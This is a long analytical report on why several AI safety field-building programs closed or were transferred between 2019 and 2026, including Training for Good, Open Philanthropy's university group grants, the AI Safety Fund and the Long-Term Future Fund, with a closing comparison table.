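Atlas had 15 employees in 2023. Vollmer wrote that he and others planned to look for work in AI safety, but he did not say at which organizations or how many staff would do the same.

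### Seven experiments at Training for Good

Training for Good started in September 2021 with a $175,000 seed grant from Charity Entrepreneurship, which recruits founders and helps them start charities. The founders used their first year to explore and tried about seven programs. In late 2022, Training for Good announced that it had stopped six of them.

Training for Good kept only the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, for people who wanted to work on European policy toward AI and other new technologies. It began in June 2022 with 12 fellows, who spent eight weeks in a reading group and a week training in Brussels. Six then took paid four-month placements at think tanks, and four got help applying for jobs at the European Commission and similar institutions. The organizers counted seven placements and thought the fellowship was far more valuable than anything else they had tried.

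They gave "focus" as their main reason for dropping the rest. They had spread themselves thin to learn as much as possible, and now wanted to put all their effort into the best program and others like it. They would run only fellowships that placed early-career people directly into jobs that are hard to enter. These programs also gave quick feedback, because the team could see within about six months whether fellows were getting job offers.

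Organizers could judge a program less promising than the alternatives even if it seemed to have helped participants. Several people who took Impactful Policy Careers, a short course on planning a career in policy, later changed jobs and attributed the change partly to the course. Former trainees and interns took over the course and were already recruiting for another round. The organizers offered to share materials with anyone who wanted to continue the other programs.

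They had more specific doubts about two of the six:

- Negotiating for Good taught 35 people to negotiate their salaries so that they could give more to charity. Participants liked it and became more confident, but the organizers were not sure it did good overall. Some people might stay in a slightly better-paid job when they would have been more useful working for a charity, or when a different career would have let them donate much more.
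- Impact Grantmaking trained about ten people to assess grants. Most had no money to give away, so they never saw how the lessons applied, and the organizers considered the pilot largely unsuccessful. They also thought that FTX's program for letting individuals distribute grants had probably met the need. FTX's collapse removed that justification but not the problems with the pilot.

The other three were a contest for critiques of important ideas in effective altruism, a three-day online boot camp for entrepreneurs, and subsidized coaching for 20 leaders and promising individuals. The team noted that a growing number of other coaches served the same community.

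Lack of money does not seem to have driven these decisions. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* reports that the three-person team had raised $1.54 million by January 2023, and that the founders considered the discontinued programs less promising than their current ones.

Training for Good chose the policy fellowship on the evidence of one cohort. The placements were a weak test of success because Training for Good paid the fellows' stipends, and a think tank may accept a free researcher it would not have hired. A preference for quick feedback also favors programs whose results are easy to count, so coaching might have looked worse than it was. The founders planned an outside review for the second half of 2023 to estimate how many fellows would have found similar careers anyway. Stopping the other programs before then was still reasonable, since three people could hardly have run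 seven programs well while waiting for better evidence.

### Two successors

The reorganized charity added a second fellowship, Tarbell, for early-career journalists. More than 950 people applied for its first year, 2023, and five got places. Three worked at *Time*, one at Coda, and one received support to freelance for the *New Yorker*. At first, fellows could cover any major global problem, including poverty and animal welfare. For 2024, the program narrowed its focus to artificial intelligence, according to a Manifund funding application by its director, Cillian Crosson, who co-founded Training for Good.

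The two fellowships then separated. In late 2023 Training for Good advertised for an executive director to launch the Talos Institute in 2024, with the policy fellowship as its main program. The institute became Talos Network and renamed the program the Talos Fellowship. Tarbell continued under Crosson and became the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. It was probably using that name by January 2025, when it opened an EA Forum account, though it could have renamed the account later.

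Training for Good no longer seems to operate as a separate organization. Talos describes itself as "formerly Training for Good", and Tarbell has used Training for Good as a business name under its US fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund. Neither successor still runs the mix of programs that Training for Good started with.

Talos is about four times the size of the original policy fellowship. Conrad's appeal, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, put the number of fellows at 40 to 50 a year. The appeal raised nothing on Manifund, but the program went ahead, and *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025) describes a spring cohort of 20. Talos Network says a six-month placement costs €20,000. A $129,000 grant, listed in Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026), would pay for about five or six placements.

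The Tarbell Fellowship now lasts a year, including nine months in a newsroom, and its latest round runs from June 2026 to May 2027. Hosts in the previous round included the *Guardian*, Bloomberg and NBC News. The Tarbell Center also funds reporting on AI and publishes *Transformer*. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the SFF, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

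Those backers have drawn criticism, which a policy fellowship would be less likely to face. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* questioned whether people worried about AI should pay the salaries of reporters who cover it. Crosson replied that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. NBC has told its readers that the Future of Life Institute partly funds the Center. This lets readers judge the coverage, but it does not settle whether the money affects which stories get written.

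## University group grants and the AI Safety Fund: programs transferred to another organization

Training for Good turned its two remaining fellowships into new organizations. In 2025, two other programs went to existing organizations. Open Philanthropy closed its grant program for university groups in July and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a small field-building nonprofit. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for research into the dangers of the most advanced AI models, passed to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of AI developers, because the nonprofit that managed the fund had run out of money.

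### Sending effective altruism groups back to their earlier funder

University groups introduce students to a field through reading groups and talks. Their organizers need money for food, rooms and retreats, and some want to be paid for their time. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) funded organizers at selected universities until 2022. It then ended those programs and sent the organizers to Open Philanthropy, as it explained in *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*. Open Philanthropy's new program, the University Organizer Fellowship, also accepted groups interested in AI safety, biosecurity, forecasting or rationality. It awarded about $6.8 million to organizers at more than 100 universities between 2022 and 2024, according to the *University Organizer Fellowship* grant page.

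*Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced on December 10, 2024, that effective altruism groups would once again have to apply to CEA for funding from January. Open Philanthropy now made grants in more areas than in 2022 and often wanted to move its small grants elsewhere. Funding student groups well also took an unusual amount of attention. CEA already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew them better than a grantmaker who mostly saw their applications. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the program but was not set up to be an excellent one.

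CEA took over only part of Open Philanthropy's funding for university groups. It agreed to pay group expenses, but set amounts for particular items where Open Philanthropy had let groups decide. It had already taken over the funding of two full-time organizers that summer. It did not take over pay for part-time organizers, and Open Philanthropy stopped offering this pay to new undergraduate applicants in every kind of group, including AI safety groups. Undergraduate organizers in the United States had typically received $21 to $27 an hour.

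Rose called this a difficult decision. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, stipends had increased organizers' motivation and working hours, but organizers also reported that other students often viewed the payments negatively. Habryka, who had closed the Lightcone Offices in 2023, objected that giving up a cost-effective grant to look frugal wastes money, and that a club devoted to cost-effectiveness would struggle to explain the choice. Another reader replied that the surveys did not show that paid organizers were worth their cost, and that paying them might weaken a group's appeal to altruism. Rose published no figures from the surveys, so readers could not settle the question. One student, commenting on the Centre for Effective Altruism's own announcement, said a stipend had done the most to make starting a group possible, because they would probably have needed a job without it.

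The new funder, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), was separating from its parent charity in mid-2025 and could not pay out any money in June or July. Groups that needed a grant before August had to apply by May 23, according to CEA's *Important announcement for groups*.

### What Kairos offered AI safety groups

In December 2024, Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups because it saw no clear candidate to fund them instead. Seven months later, it closed the rest of its program, effective immediately, and named Kairos as the new funder for most of the groups. It described Kairos as a strong team with a substantive record of supporting organizers, and said that its view of the groups' value had not changed.

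Kairos was only about a year old, and its record consisted largely of the Fieldbuilder Support Program, a mentoring scheme for organizers. Open Philanthropy knew Kairos's work as its funder. Its grant notice, *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*, lists $886,285 for advising, workshops and mentorship for AI safety groups. Neither organization mentioned an open competition for the role.

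Kairos planned to combine the grants with its mentoring, according to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, published on July 22 (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025). Each group would first get $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget its organizers drafted with a mentor's help. Kairos expected to fund groups at about the same level as before and to keep a similar standard for admission.

Payment became simpler for many organizers. Open Philanthropy had sent grants to their personal bank accounts, which could complicate their taxes. Under the new arrangement, groups with no legal entity would use BERI as their fiscal sponsor and receive a card with a spending limit. Some graduate students could still receive a stipend, though Covarrubias and Topaz had not decided how to pay them.

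The transfer mainly disadvantaged newcomers who wanted money without mentorship. Kairos offered separate Pathfinder Support Grants all year and promised a decision within a month, but according to its *Pathfinder Fellowship* site, first-time applicants would usually have to complete the fellowship first. The first fellowship deadline was August 6, only 15 days after the announcement and during many universities' summer break. Kairos made exceptions for groups in unusual circumstances, and a later round accepted applications until November 23.

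Pathfinder is only for groups that focus on AI safety or policy, and Kairos referred effective altruism groups to CEA. A reader had asked in December what would happen to university clubs for forecasting, biosecurity or rationality, which belonged to neither category. Open Philanthropy did not mention these clubs in its closing notice, or explain which AI safety groups fell outside the "most" that it was handing over. Such clubs could still seek other grants. In November 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy separately recommended about $35,000 for a biosecurity course and club events in Cambridge.

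Kairos reports that in fall 2025, the first term after the transfer, Pathfinder supported 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries. That is the closest published figure to a count of funded groups, though it may leave out groups that received only a Support Grant. By the second half of 2026, the program had more than 100 organizers a term, and Kairos planned to hire a dedicated team, start groups at more leading universities, and pay regional organizers who would each help several groups.

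Kairos also estimated that about 80 people had found full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. It found them with an automated search and checked each case by hand. The total includes people from its much larger research mentoring program, so it is weak evidence of the student groups' effect. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large share of these careers, partly because many of these people had used only its programs, but it has no comparison group.

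### Why the AI Safety Fund needed a new manager

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn. The four companies, which had founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) earlier that year, wanted outside researchers to develop better ways to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to the FMF's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Meridian Institute would administer the fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, AI company experts and people with grantmaking experience.

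Meridian was a nonprofit consultancy and fiscal sponsor, founded in 1997, that brought people together to work on problems such as climate change, food systems and public health. Its first round of AI Safety Fund grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and in late 2024 the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

On May 12, 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would wind down. It attributed the decision to a shrinking supply of new projects and a poor funding climate for US nonprofits. Its board chair wrote, "We're out of runway," and said that recent policy shifts had worsened an already difficult financial position. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff, find new sponsors for the organizations it hosted, and finish winding down by the end of September. It was still seeking money for the transition.

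Meridian gave no reason related to AI. The fund had money and wealthy backers, but it depended on an administrator that had run out of other work. A program can therefore lose its administrator even when its own donors are satisfied. Small projects with a fiscal sponsor face the same risk.

### Choosing the recipient and moving the work

Open Philanthropy chose Kairos and publicly took responsibility for the choice. It is less clear who chose the FMF. The AI Safety Fund announced the transfer in an unsigned notice on its website, without saying whether Meridian, the companies or the philanthropic donors had made the decision. The FMF was an obvious candidate, since its founding members had provided much of the money and it had worked with the fund from the start. But the philanthropic donors had given to a fund with an outside administrator, and their opinion of the change is not public.

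Open Philanthropy stopped accepting applications to its program, and Kairos began deciding on applications under its own rules. The handover did not require Open Philanthropy to transfer its own money, and its grantmakers stayed at Open Philanthropy. Kairos already had staff and mentors, so it could open the new program on the day it announced it.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took over a fund with money still to spend and applicants waiting for an answer. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) put the fund's total size at $12 million. At most $8 million would have been left after the first round, before subtracting Meridian's costs. This was a large responsibility for an organization with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. The FMF has not said whether anyone from Meridian joined it. By June 13, a month after Meridian's announcement, the FMF was giving out its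 own email address for questions about the fund.

Applicants from late 2024 had to wait until November 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. The FMF published the list on December 11 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The change of managers may have caused part of the delay, but carefully reviewing so many technical proposals would have taken months anyway. The FMF did not say how much of the review Meridian had completed, so it is unclear which organization effectively chose the grantees. The awards suggest that most of the fund's money was not lost in Meridian's financial crisis.

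### Independence after the transfer

Kairos makes its own decisions about student groups, but it depends heavily on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which used to make those decisions. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years and thanked the funder's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Coefficient Giving therefore no longer assesses each group but still has a good deal of influence over which kinds of groups get support.

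A mentor who talks with an organizer regularly can spot problems that a written application would not show, which is one reason Open Philanthropy wanted a more hands-on funder. But organizers may be less frank about a struggling group if they know their mentor's organization also decides their budget. Kairos has also taken over SPAR, a research mentoring program, and a series of workshops, so trouble at Kairos would now affect several routes into the field.

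The change at the AI Safety Fund was greater. In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described Meridian as the fund's "independent administrator". The Forum now manages the fund directly. All six members of the Forum's board work for its member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund pays researchers to find dangerous capabilities in models like the ones these companies sell.

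The fund was never fully independent of the industry, because AI companies gave much of the money and had experts on the advisory committee. But Meridian, which had no AI products to defend, was an intermediary between the donors and the researchers. The FMF did not mention the committee when it announced the transfer and the second round, so the committee may no longer have a role.

According to the fund's notice, the reason for the transfer was the FMF's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers", which would help it match research to new safety priorities. This is reasonable because developers know which capabilities are appearing in their unreleased models and which tests they lack. An outside researcher without that information could spend a year building a test that nobody needs. Developers may also be more willing to use a test if they helped decide it was worth building.

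One of the AI Safety Fund's best-known results came from a grant that Meridian administered. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, used the grant to create the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well an AI model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments. Safety teams and regulators can now use the test. The fund was therefore able to produce something useful to developers while an outside organization ran it, probably because company experts were already giving advice.

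Nobody seems to have published an objection to the transfer itself. The obvious concern is that researchers hoping for another grant may avoid embarrassing the FMF's members, or that the FMF may favor questions its members are comfortable with. The fund's second round does not appear to have avoided uncomfortable topics. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect when AI agents are scheming, and FAR AI received one to measure a gap between the safety of language models and the strength of their attackers. However, the fund had chosen the topics for that round while Meridian was still in charge.

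The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has arranged outside review for another project. It and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio are funding a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out biological work, and an independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results before publication, according to *Latest from the FMF*. The board's purpose is to keep dangerous information from spreading, but a similar panel could choose the fund's grants and publish its reasons. The FMF plans to spend the fund's remaining money, at most $2.8 million, on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. Those grants will test its independence better than the second round did, because this time the FMF will decide what counts as a bottleneck.

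## The Long-Term Future Fund: closed with money left and successors named (2026)

In August 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided to close it while they still had about $3.7 million. They decided to give a quarter of the money to a new fund with a new team and direct the rest themselves. They also retired the LTFF's name, whereas the AI Safety Fund kept its name when the Frontier Model Forum took it over. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explained these decisions in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).

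The fund had been short of money in 2023 but no longer was. Manifund put its AI safety grants in 2025 at $1.2 million, and at that rate the balance would have lasted about three years. Most of Parikh's reasons for closing the fund concern how he and his colleagues wanted to spend their time.

### Why the managers stepped back

Parikh said that he was speaking for himself and that the other managers might disagree with parts of his explanation. He began by saying that, since the LTFF started, several other funders had set up programs that make many grants for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building, and that the LTFF's managers were regularly advising new ones.

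Parikh and the other managers wanted to leave the fund because they had other work that they considered more valuable. He gave the example of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, had just started. Parikh still thought there had rarely been a more exciting time to make grants, because employees of AI companies might soon give away billions of dollars. Some managers planned to keep making grants part time, through Lightcone Commons or through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which Parikh also runs.

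Parikh did not want to solve the problem by making grants full time. He accepted that full-time grantmakers are better at handling many small applications, but he thought they spend too little time building organizations or doing technical work to form deep judgements. This makes it hard for them to back ideas that others have overlooked or look down on. Their commitments to the community also make it harder to change direction. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who mostly ran organizations or did research, and who made grants on the side.

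That design was one cause of the fund's long delays in 2023, because its part-time managers had other jobs. The new fund's head, Lowe Lundin, instead promised a full-time team in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. He pointed to the Animal Welfare Fund, also part of EA Funds, which he believed had done well mainly because its leader went full time. Both men could be right if full-time staff answer faster and part-time specialists choose better grants. Neither compared how grants from the two kinds of fund had turned out.

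Parikh also described friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which housed the fund. Most grants caused no difficulty, but many of those he was most excited about were legally complex, such as grants to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy. Some also put CEA's reputation at risk. These grants took disproportionate time, and Parikh found he was adjusting which grants he considered to fit what CEA could handle.

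CEA's checks dated back to at least 2019. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) presented the managers' choices as recommendations, which CEA would test against its charitable objectives and for practical obstacles. Parikh thought CEA had made a reasonable tradeoff, but not one he wanted to make himself. He added that the new fund could still make such grants and that CEA was working on smoother procedures. The friction was therefore a reason for him to leave, but it did not lead CEA to give up this kind of grantmaking.

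### How far other funders had filled the niche

Small grants were easier to find in 2026 than in 2017. In July, the platform grantmaking.ai was offering grants of $5,000 to $50,000 from a $1 million round, according to *Open Thread 441* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", who choose which projects to fund. Its page *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. People changing careers could apply to the program that Coefficient Giving passed to BlueDot in September.

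Getting a funder to consider an application could still be difficult. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, but it is a private fund whose managers choose the recipients. The SFF guarantees consideration in its main round only to applicants who first receive one of its Speculation Grants, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have published a list of high-priority projects in a call for founders, which *Navigating Transformative AI* describes. Lundin thought that starting with what a funder believes should exist works well for ideas someone already has in mind. He also wanted an open application process, to find projects that nobody had thought to request.

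Parikh also wanted to preserve a well-known place where people with promising early projects could apply at any time, without an introduction. Lundin went further and said that small, speculative projects needed many more funders. He had a reason to emphasize the gap because he was raising money for the new fund, and Parikh, who was leaving, had a reason to emphasize how much others were doing. But the people closing the LTFF would have had little reason to spend $0.9 million starting another fund if others had completely met the need. By 2026, career grants seem to have had capable alternatives, while funding that anyone with an unusual early project could apply for was still scarce.

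The Transformative AI Fund is also narrower than the LTFF in one respect. The LTFF could support work on any risk to humanity's long-term future, although it had come to focus mostly on AI. The new fund does not support biosecurity or nuclear projects unless they involve AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities in those fields and have little expertise in them. People working to prevent pandemics without a connection to AI have therefore lost a possible funder, though the LTFF had seldom made such grants in recent years.

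### Dividing the remaining money

The managers believed that donors had trusted them in particular to use the money as intended, so they thought the fund should close when they left. They saw their duty as getting the greatest expected impact from the donations within the fund's scope. About $2.8 million would go to existing applications and to projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. Lundin could recommend how to use the larger share, but the LTFF's managers would make the final decisions.

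Most of the larger share was to go through Lightcone Commons. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka expected about $2 million from the LTFF. That would leave roughly $0.8 million for applications the managers handled in their usual way, enough for about 19 grants at the fund's historical average grant size.

The argument from trust supports leaving $2.8 million with the old managers, but it supports the seed grant less well, because the LTFF's donors could not have chosen a team that did not yet exist. Parikh defended the grant by saying that a new fund with no money would have to raise some before it could support anyone or build a record. He would also advise the new fund and pass on what the LTFF had learned. A donor who mainly valued open applications would probably approve. One who gave because they trusted Parikh's or Habryka's judgement might have preferred the managers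 to spend everything themselves, but Parikh did not want to lower the fund's standards just to spend the money before closing.

The arrangements for pending applications were more careful than those many applicants had in 2023. The managers sent almost all the applications they had permission to share to Lightcone Commons, where applicants could update them instead of starting again. The LTFF also continued to consider pending applications for its own remaining money and promised everyone an answer. With permission, it could pass a promising application to Lundin's team, even after deciding not to fund it, and would tell the applicant.

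### How the S-Process shares costs

Lightcone Commons divides grants among funders with an algorithm called the S-Process. The S stands for "simulation" because participants can simulate many ways of delegating their money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Funders had already used the software to distribute more than $100 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another program, Lightspeed Grants.

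Evaluators decide how valuable the next dollar would be to each project. The first $50,000 might let a project start, while another $50,000 would only make it more comfortable. An evaluator might therefore fund one project up to a certain amount and then switch to another. Funders can rank projects in the same way, or rank the evaluators and let them choose. When several participants want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets.

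Ignoring fees, suppose a foundation backs an evaluator named Ana with $2 million, and a private donor backs another named Ben with $1 million. Ana wants a course for new researchers to get $90,000, and Ben wants it to get $150,000.

- They share the first $90,000 two to one, so the foundation pays $60,000 and the donor pays $30,000.
- Only Ben wants to go further, so his donor pays the remaining $60,000.

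The foundation pays $60,000 of the course's $150,000, and the donor pays $90,000. Without the donor, Ana would have spent $90,000 on the course, so she has $30,000 more for the next project on her list. If the donor withdraws, the course gets $90,000, all from the foundation.

In the same example, Ana could cheat by hiding her interest in the course. Ben's donor would then pay the full $150,000, and the foundation would save $60,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who served as an evaluator in the first round, admitted in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people could game the process to some extent, but he thought it would be obvious if they did. By default, all funders and evaluators can see one another's priorities, which makes cheating easier to notice.

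Funders can also read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money. That would have helped the donor who was considering a donation to AI Safety Support in 2023 and had to guess what the LTFF's silence meant. For urgent projects, a funder can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If the project later wins money in the regular round, the platform first repays that budget.

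No participant in Lightcone Commons can veto a grant, and a project can succeed if a single evaluator with enough money likes it. At the LTFF, an application needed a high enough average score, so one manager who strongly disliked it could cause its rejection. The Lightcone Commons approach suits the unusual projects that Parikh wanted to support, but it also removes a check on projects that most evaluators consider harmful. Habryka, who had closed the Lightcone Offices partly because he feared growing the field indiscriminately, now runs a platform that doesn't restrict whom evaluators may recommend, although he selects many of the evaluators and can refuse to process a particular grant through Lightcone's own legal entities.

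Mowshowitz had been an SFF recommender four times, and he thought its version of the process was under severe strain. In 2026 he and his colleagues had to consider more than 200 applications in a job that was supposed to take 30 hours, which left about nine minutes per application before meetings. He often worked much longer and still felt short of time. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can ignore applications outside their expertise, which should help, but applicants in neglected subjects may get little attention.

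### Conflicts of interest

Under the managers' arrangement, the same few people held several roles. Habryka helped decide where the LTFF's money went, ran the platform that would handle most of it, and was one of the platform's evaluators. Parikh led the LTFF and the ARM Fund, which planned to put about $2 million into the same round. He was also an evaluator there and an adviser to the fund that received the seed grant.

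Lightcone normally charges funders 3 percent for the platform and 2 percent for the evaluators. It waived both fees on the LTFF's contribution, a saving of about $100,000 on $2 million. Parikh said the waiver was meant to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest.

A commenter on the closure post welcomed the waiver but thought it missed the larger problem of bias in who would get the money. In such a small field, many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, which the commenter thought was inevitable and acceptable if everyone recognized it.

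The commenter was right that the waiver deals with the smaller conflict. It does not even remove all of Lightcone's financial interest, because a new platform benefits from having a well-known fund in its first round. Jaan Tallinn had also offered $10 million if others matched it, and a larger round brings in more fees. But the other funders on Habryka's tentative list had about $12.3 million planned, so Tallinn's offer did not appear to depend on the LTFF's money.

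Most of the other safeguards rely on openness within the platform. Evaluators can comment on one another's recommendations, and funders who distrust Habryka or Parikh can follow someone else. But the LTFF's past donors cannot switch evaluators, because they have already given their money. Lightcone's staff also rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. A reader of Habryka's post asked how much this would influence where the money went. Evaluators may be free to ignore the ratings, but with hundreds of applications to consider, they will probably use them to decide what to read first.

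### Why the name went too

Parikh decided not to hand the LTFF's name to Lundin, although doing so would have been simpler for donors and applicants. He thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. A new team using the same name would start with a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned. If the fund had a new name, donors would have to treat it as a new effort, and Lundin could build his own record.

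The change seems to have had this effect on at least one adviser to donors. Giving What We Can says on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page that it has not yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund and so does not include it among its recommended programs, though donors can support the fund through its site.

Dropping the name also had a drawback, because Parikh wanted to preserve a well-known place to apply, and people knew it partly by its name. A newcomer who read older advice to try the LTFF would have to learn that it had closed and find the replacement. EA Funds reduced this problem by explaining the change at the top of its *Transformative AI Fund* page. Some confusion among applicants seems better than misleading donors about who makes the decisions, since the fund's main product is its managers' judgement.

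### The successors since August 2026

The Transformative AI Fund launched on August 11, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). It typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. Its seed money would cover as few as six grants of $150,000, so it began looking for donors immediately. Lundin believed the field had enough good projects to use several times the seed money. He argued that AI safety had many programs for training people but too few organizations to employ them, and that a first grant of $25,000 could decide whether a pilot went ahead.

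When the fund launched, Lundin had not set a target for response times and was still hiring a second full-time grantmaker. He warned that applicants would wait longer during the first few months. Reliably fast responses would be an improvement on the LTFF, but a surge in applications could slow down a small full-time team too. Lundin planned to publish grant reports every quarter, with the first due before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by those reports instead of its announcement.

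Lightcone Commons accepted applications for its first round until August 23 and aimed to announce its recommendations by about October 23. Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in total. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced on its home page that the first round's grants had been decided, and it offered a report on the results there.

One reader worried that applicants might have to wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that only the first round had a fixed application period, that the average wait would later be about two months, and that direct grants would be much faster. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. The LTFF's former managers still faced legal complications after leaving CEA. Habryka had warned that grants in India were almost impossible, but a reader based there questioned this and suggested paying researchers under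 a service contract. Habryka said he would look into it.

Other funders have begun using the platform. Max Harms, who manages a fund for research on corrigibility, the topic of RAISE's first lessons, wrote in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026) that he planned to make very small grants through it. By November the platform was also taking applications for an Epistemics Fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, these applications also enter the regular round, so one form reaches both the fund and the wider group of donors. In December Mowshowitz had no time to update his annual guide to nonprofits, and in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) he promised readers an overview focused on Lightcone Commons instead.

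## Reasons for closing and what survived, compared across the cases

The table lists ten decisions to stop or transfer a program, roughly in date order. The organizers or funders gave the listed reasons at the time shown.

| Program | Stated reason | Who decided | Money left | Notice | Staff afterward | Program afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE (2019) | No money, doubts about its importance, tiredness (November 2019) | Founder | None | Unknown | Founder became a software developer; others unknown | Stopped; course materials stayed online |
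| Training for Good, six programs (2022) | Focus on the most promising program (late 2022) | Organizers | Balance unknown, but no sign of a shortage | Unknown | Stayed to run fellowships | Former trainees and interns took over one; five ended |
| Lightcone Offices (2023) | Doubts about the field, cost of running two sites (January 2023) | Habryka, with Pace's agreement | Unknown; Pace expected more funding | Eight weeks | Stayed at Lightcone | Closed; two of three resident groups moved to FAR Labs |
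| AI Safety Support (2023) | Burnout and lack of funds (July 2023 and later comments) | Hepburn | None for its own services | None; already inactive | Hepburn moved to Ashgro; others unknown | Services stopped; hosted projects continued |
| Atlas Fellowship (2023) | No funding to expand, less impact than hoped, better options for staff (November 2023) | Co-founder and staff | $2.9 million in cash, $3.2 million owed | None before the announcement | Some planned to work in AI safety; employers unknown | Ended; scholarship payments continued |
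| Center for AI Policy (2025) | No funding (May 2025) | Executive director | About $150,000 at the May appeal | About 30 days | Several looked for jobs; most outcomes unknown | Stopped; legal entity and website remained |
| AI Safety Fund (2025) | Its administrator was closing (mid-2025) | Unknown who chose the new manager | At most $8 million | About a month | Meridian planned to lay off most staff; outcomes unknown | Frontier Model Forum took over |
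| Arkose (2025) | No funding, short runway, little feedback (2025) | The team | Amount unknown | Public warning in May | Unknown | Calls ended; online resources stayed up |
| University group grants (2025) | Kairos could give more active support (July 2025) | Open Philanthropy | No shortage | None for AI safety groups | Stayed at Open Philanthropy | Kairos took over most AI safety groups |
| Long-Term Future Fund (2026) | Managers preferred other work, more funders existed, friction with its host (August 2026) | Fund managers | About $3.7 million | Unknown; managers promised to answer pending applications | Some still make grants part time | A new fund and Lightcone Commons received most of the money |

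Money trouble contributed to six of the ten decisions: RAISE, AI Safety Support, Atlas, the Center for AI Policy, Arkose and the AI Safety Fund, whose administrator had run out of money. The organizers of the other four could have continued. Only Open Philanthropy and the LTFF's managers, both funders, gave much weight to other organizations doing the work. Groups that served newcomers directly hardly ever said that someone else had made them unnecessary.

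### Four judgements that announcements combine

A closing announcement may combine four reasons: no funder will pay, the organizers no longer want to run the program, the work is weak or harmful, and other groups now do it. Each calls for a different response. If money is the only obstacle, a new donor can keep the program open. If the director is tired, the program needs a new director more than it needs a grant. A weak program might improve under someone else, but a harmful one would continue to do harm after a handover.

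The claim that nobody will fund a program is easiest to check when its organizers publish which funders they approached, how much they asked for and how each one answered. Green-Lowe published much of this for the Center for AI Policy. Arkose said it had applied to all the major funders but gave no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would have paid for a smaller version. The Atlas Fellowship letter makes the narrower claim that funders were unlikely to support hundreds of students a year.

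Even Lightcone's finances were less secure than the closing announcement suggests. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, someone from the organization named the Future Fund as a substantial source of its 2022 income, alongside Open Philanthropy and the SFF. Lightcone had therefore lost a major funder less than three months before it announced the closure. It also owed Jaan Tallinn either about $16 million or the hotel itself. Pace believed Open Philanthropy would keep paying, but he did not report an actual offer. None of this establishes that money was an unstated reason for closing.

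Hepburn said he would not continue even with full funding, and the LTFF's managers stepped back while they still had money, as Parikh explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. These decisions suggest that the organizers no longer wanted to run the programs, but they don't reveal much about the programs' value. Exhaustion can also affect a founder's opinion of the work. In the *RAISE post-mortem*, Alfrink mentioned his tiredness and his lower estimate of the project's importance in the same sentence.

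To show that a program is weak, organizers need results that could have shown it was strong, ideally compared with outcomes for similar people who did not take part. No organizer in the table published such a comparison. The Maternal Health Initiative, a global health charity, came closer. It added family planning information to the talks that health workers in Ghana give to waiting mothers. During a hospital visit in September 2023, its founders noticed problems that made them reexamine the program and then the research behind it. They concluded that this kind of work was not among the most cost-effective available, closed the charity and redirected its money. In Asterisk's *Why We Shut Down*, they call the decision deeply unusual in international development. AI safety groups have much less outside research to check their programs against.

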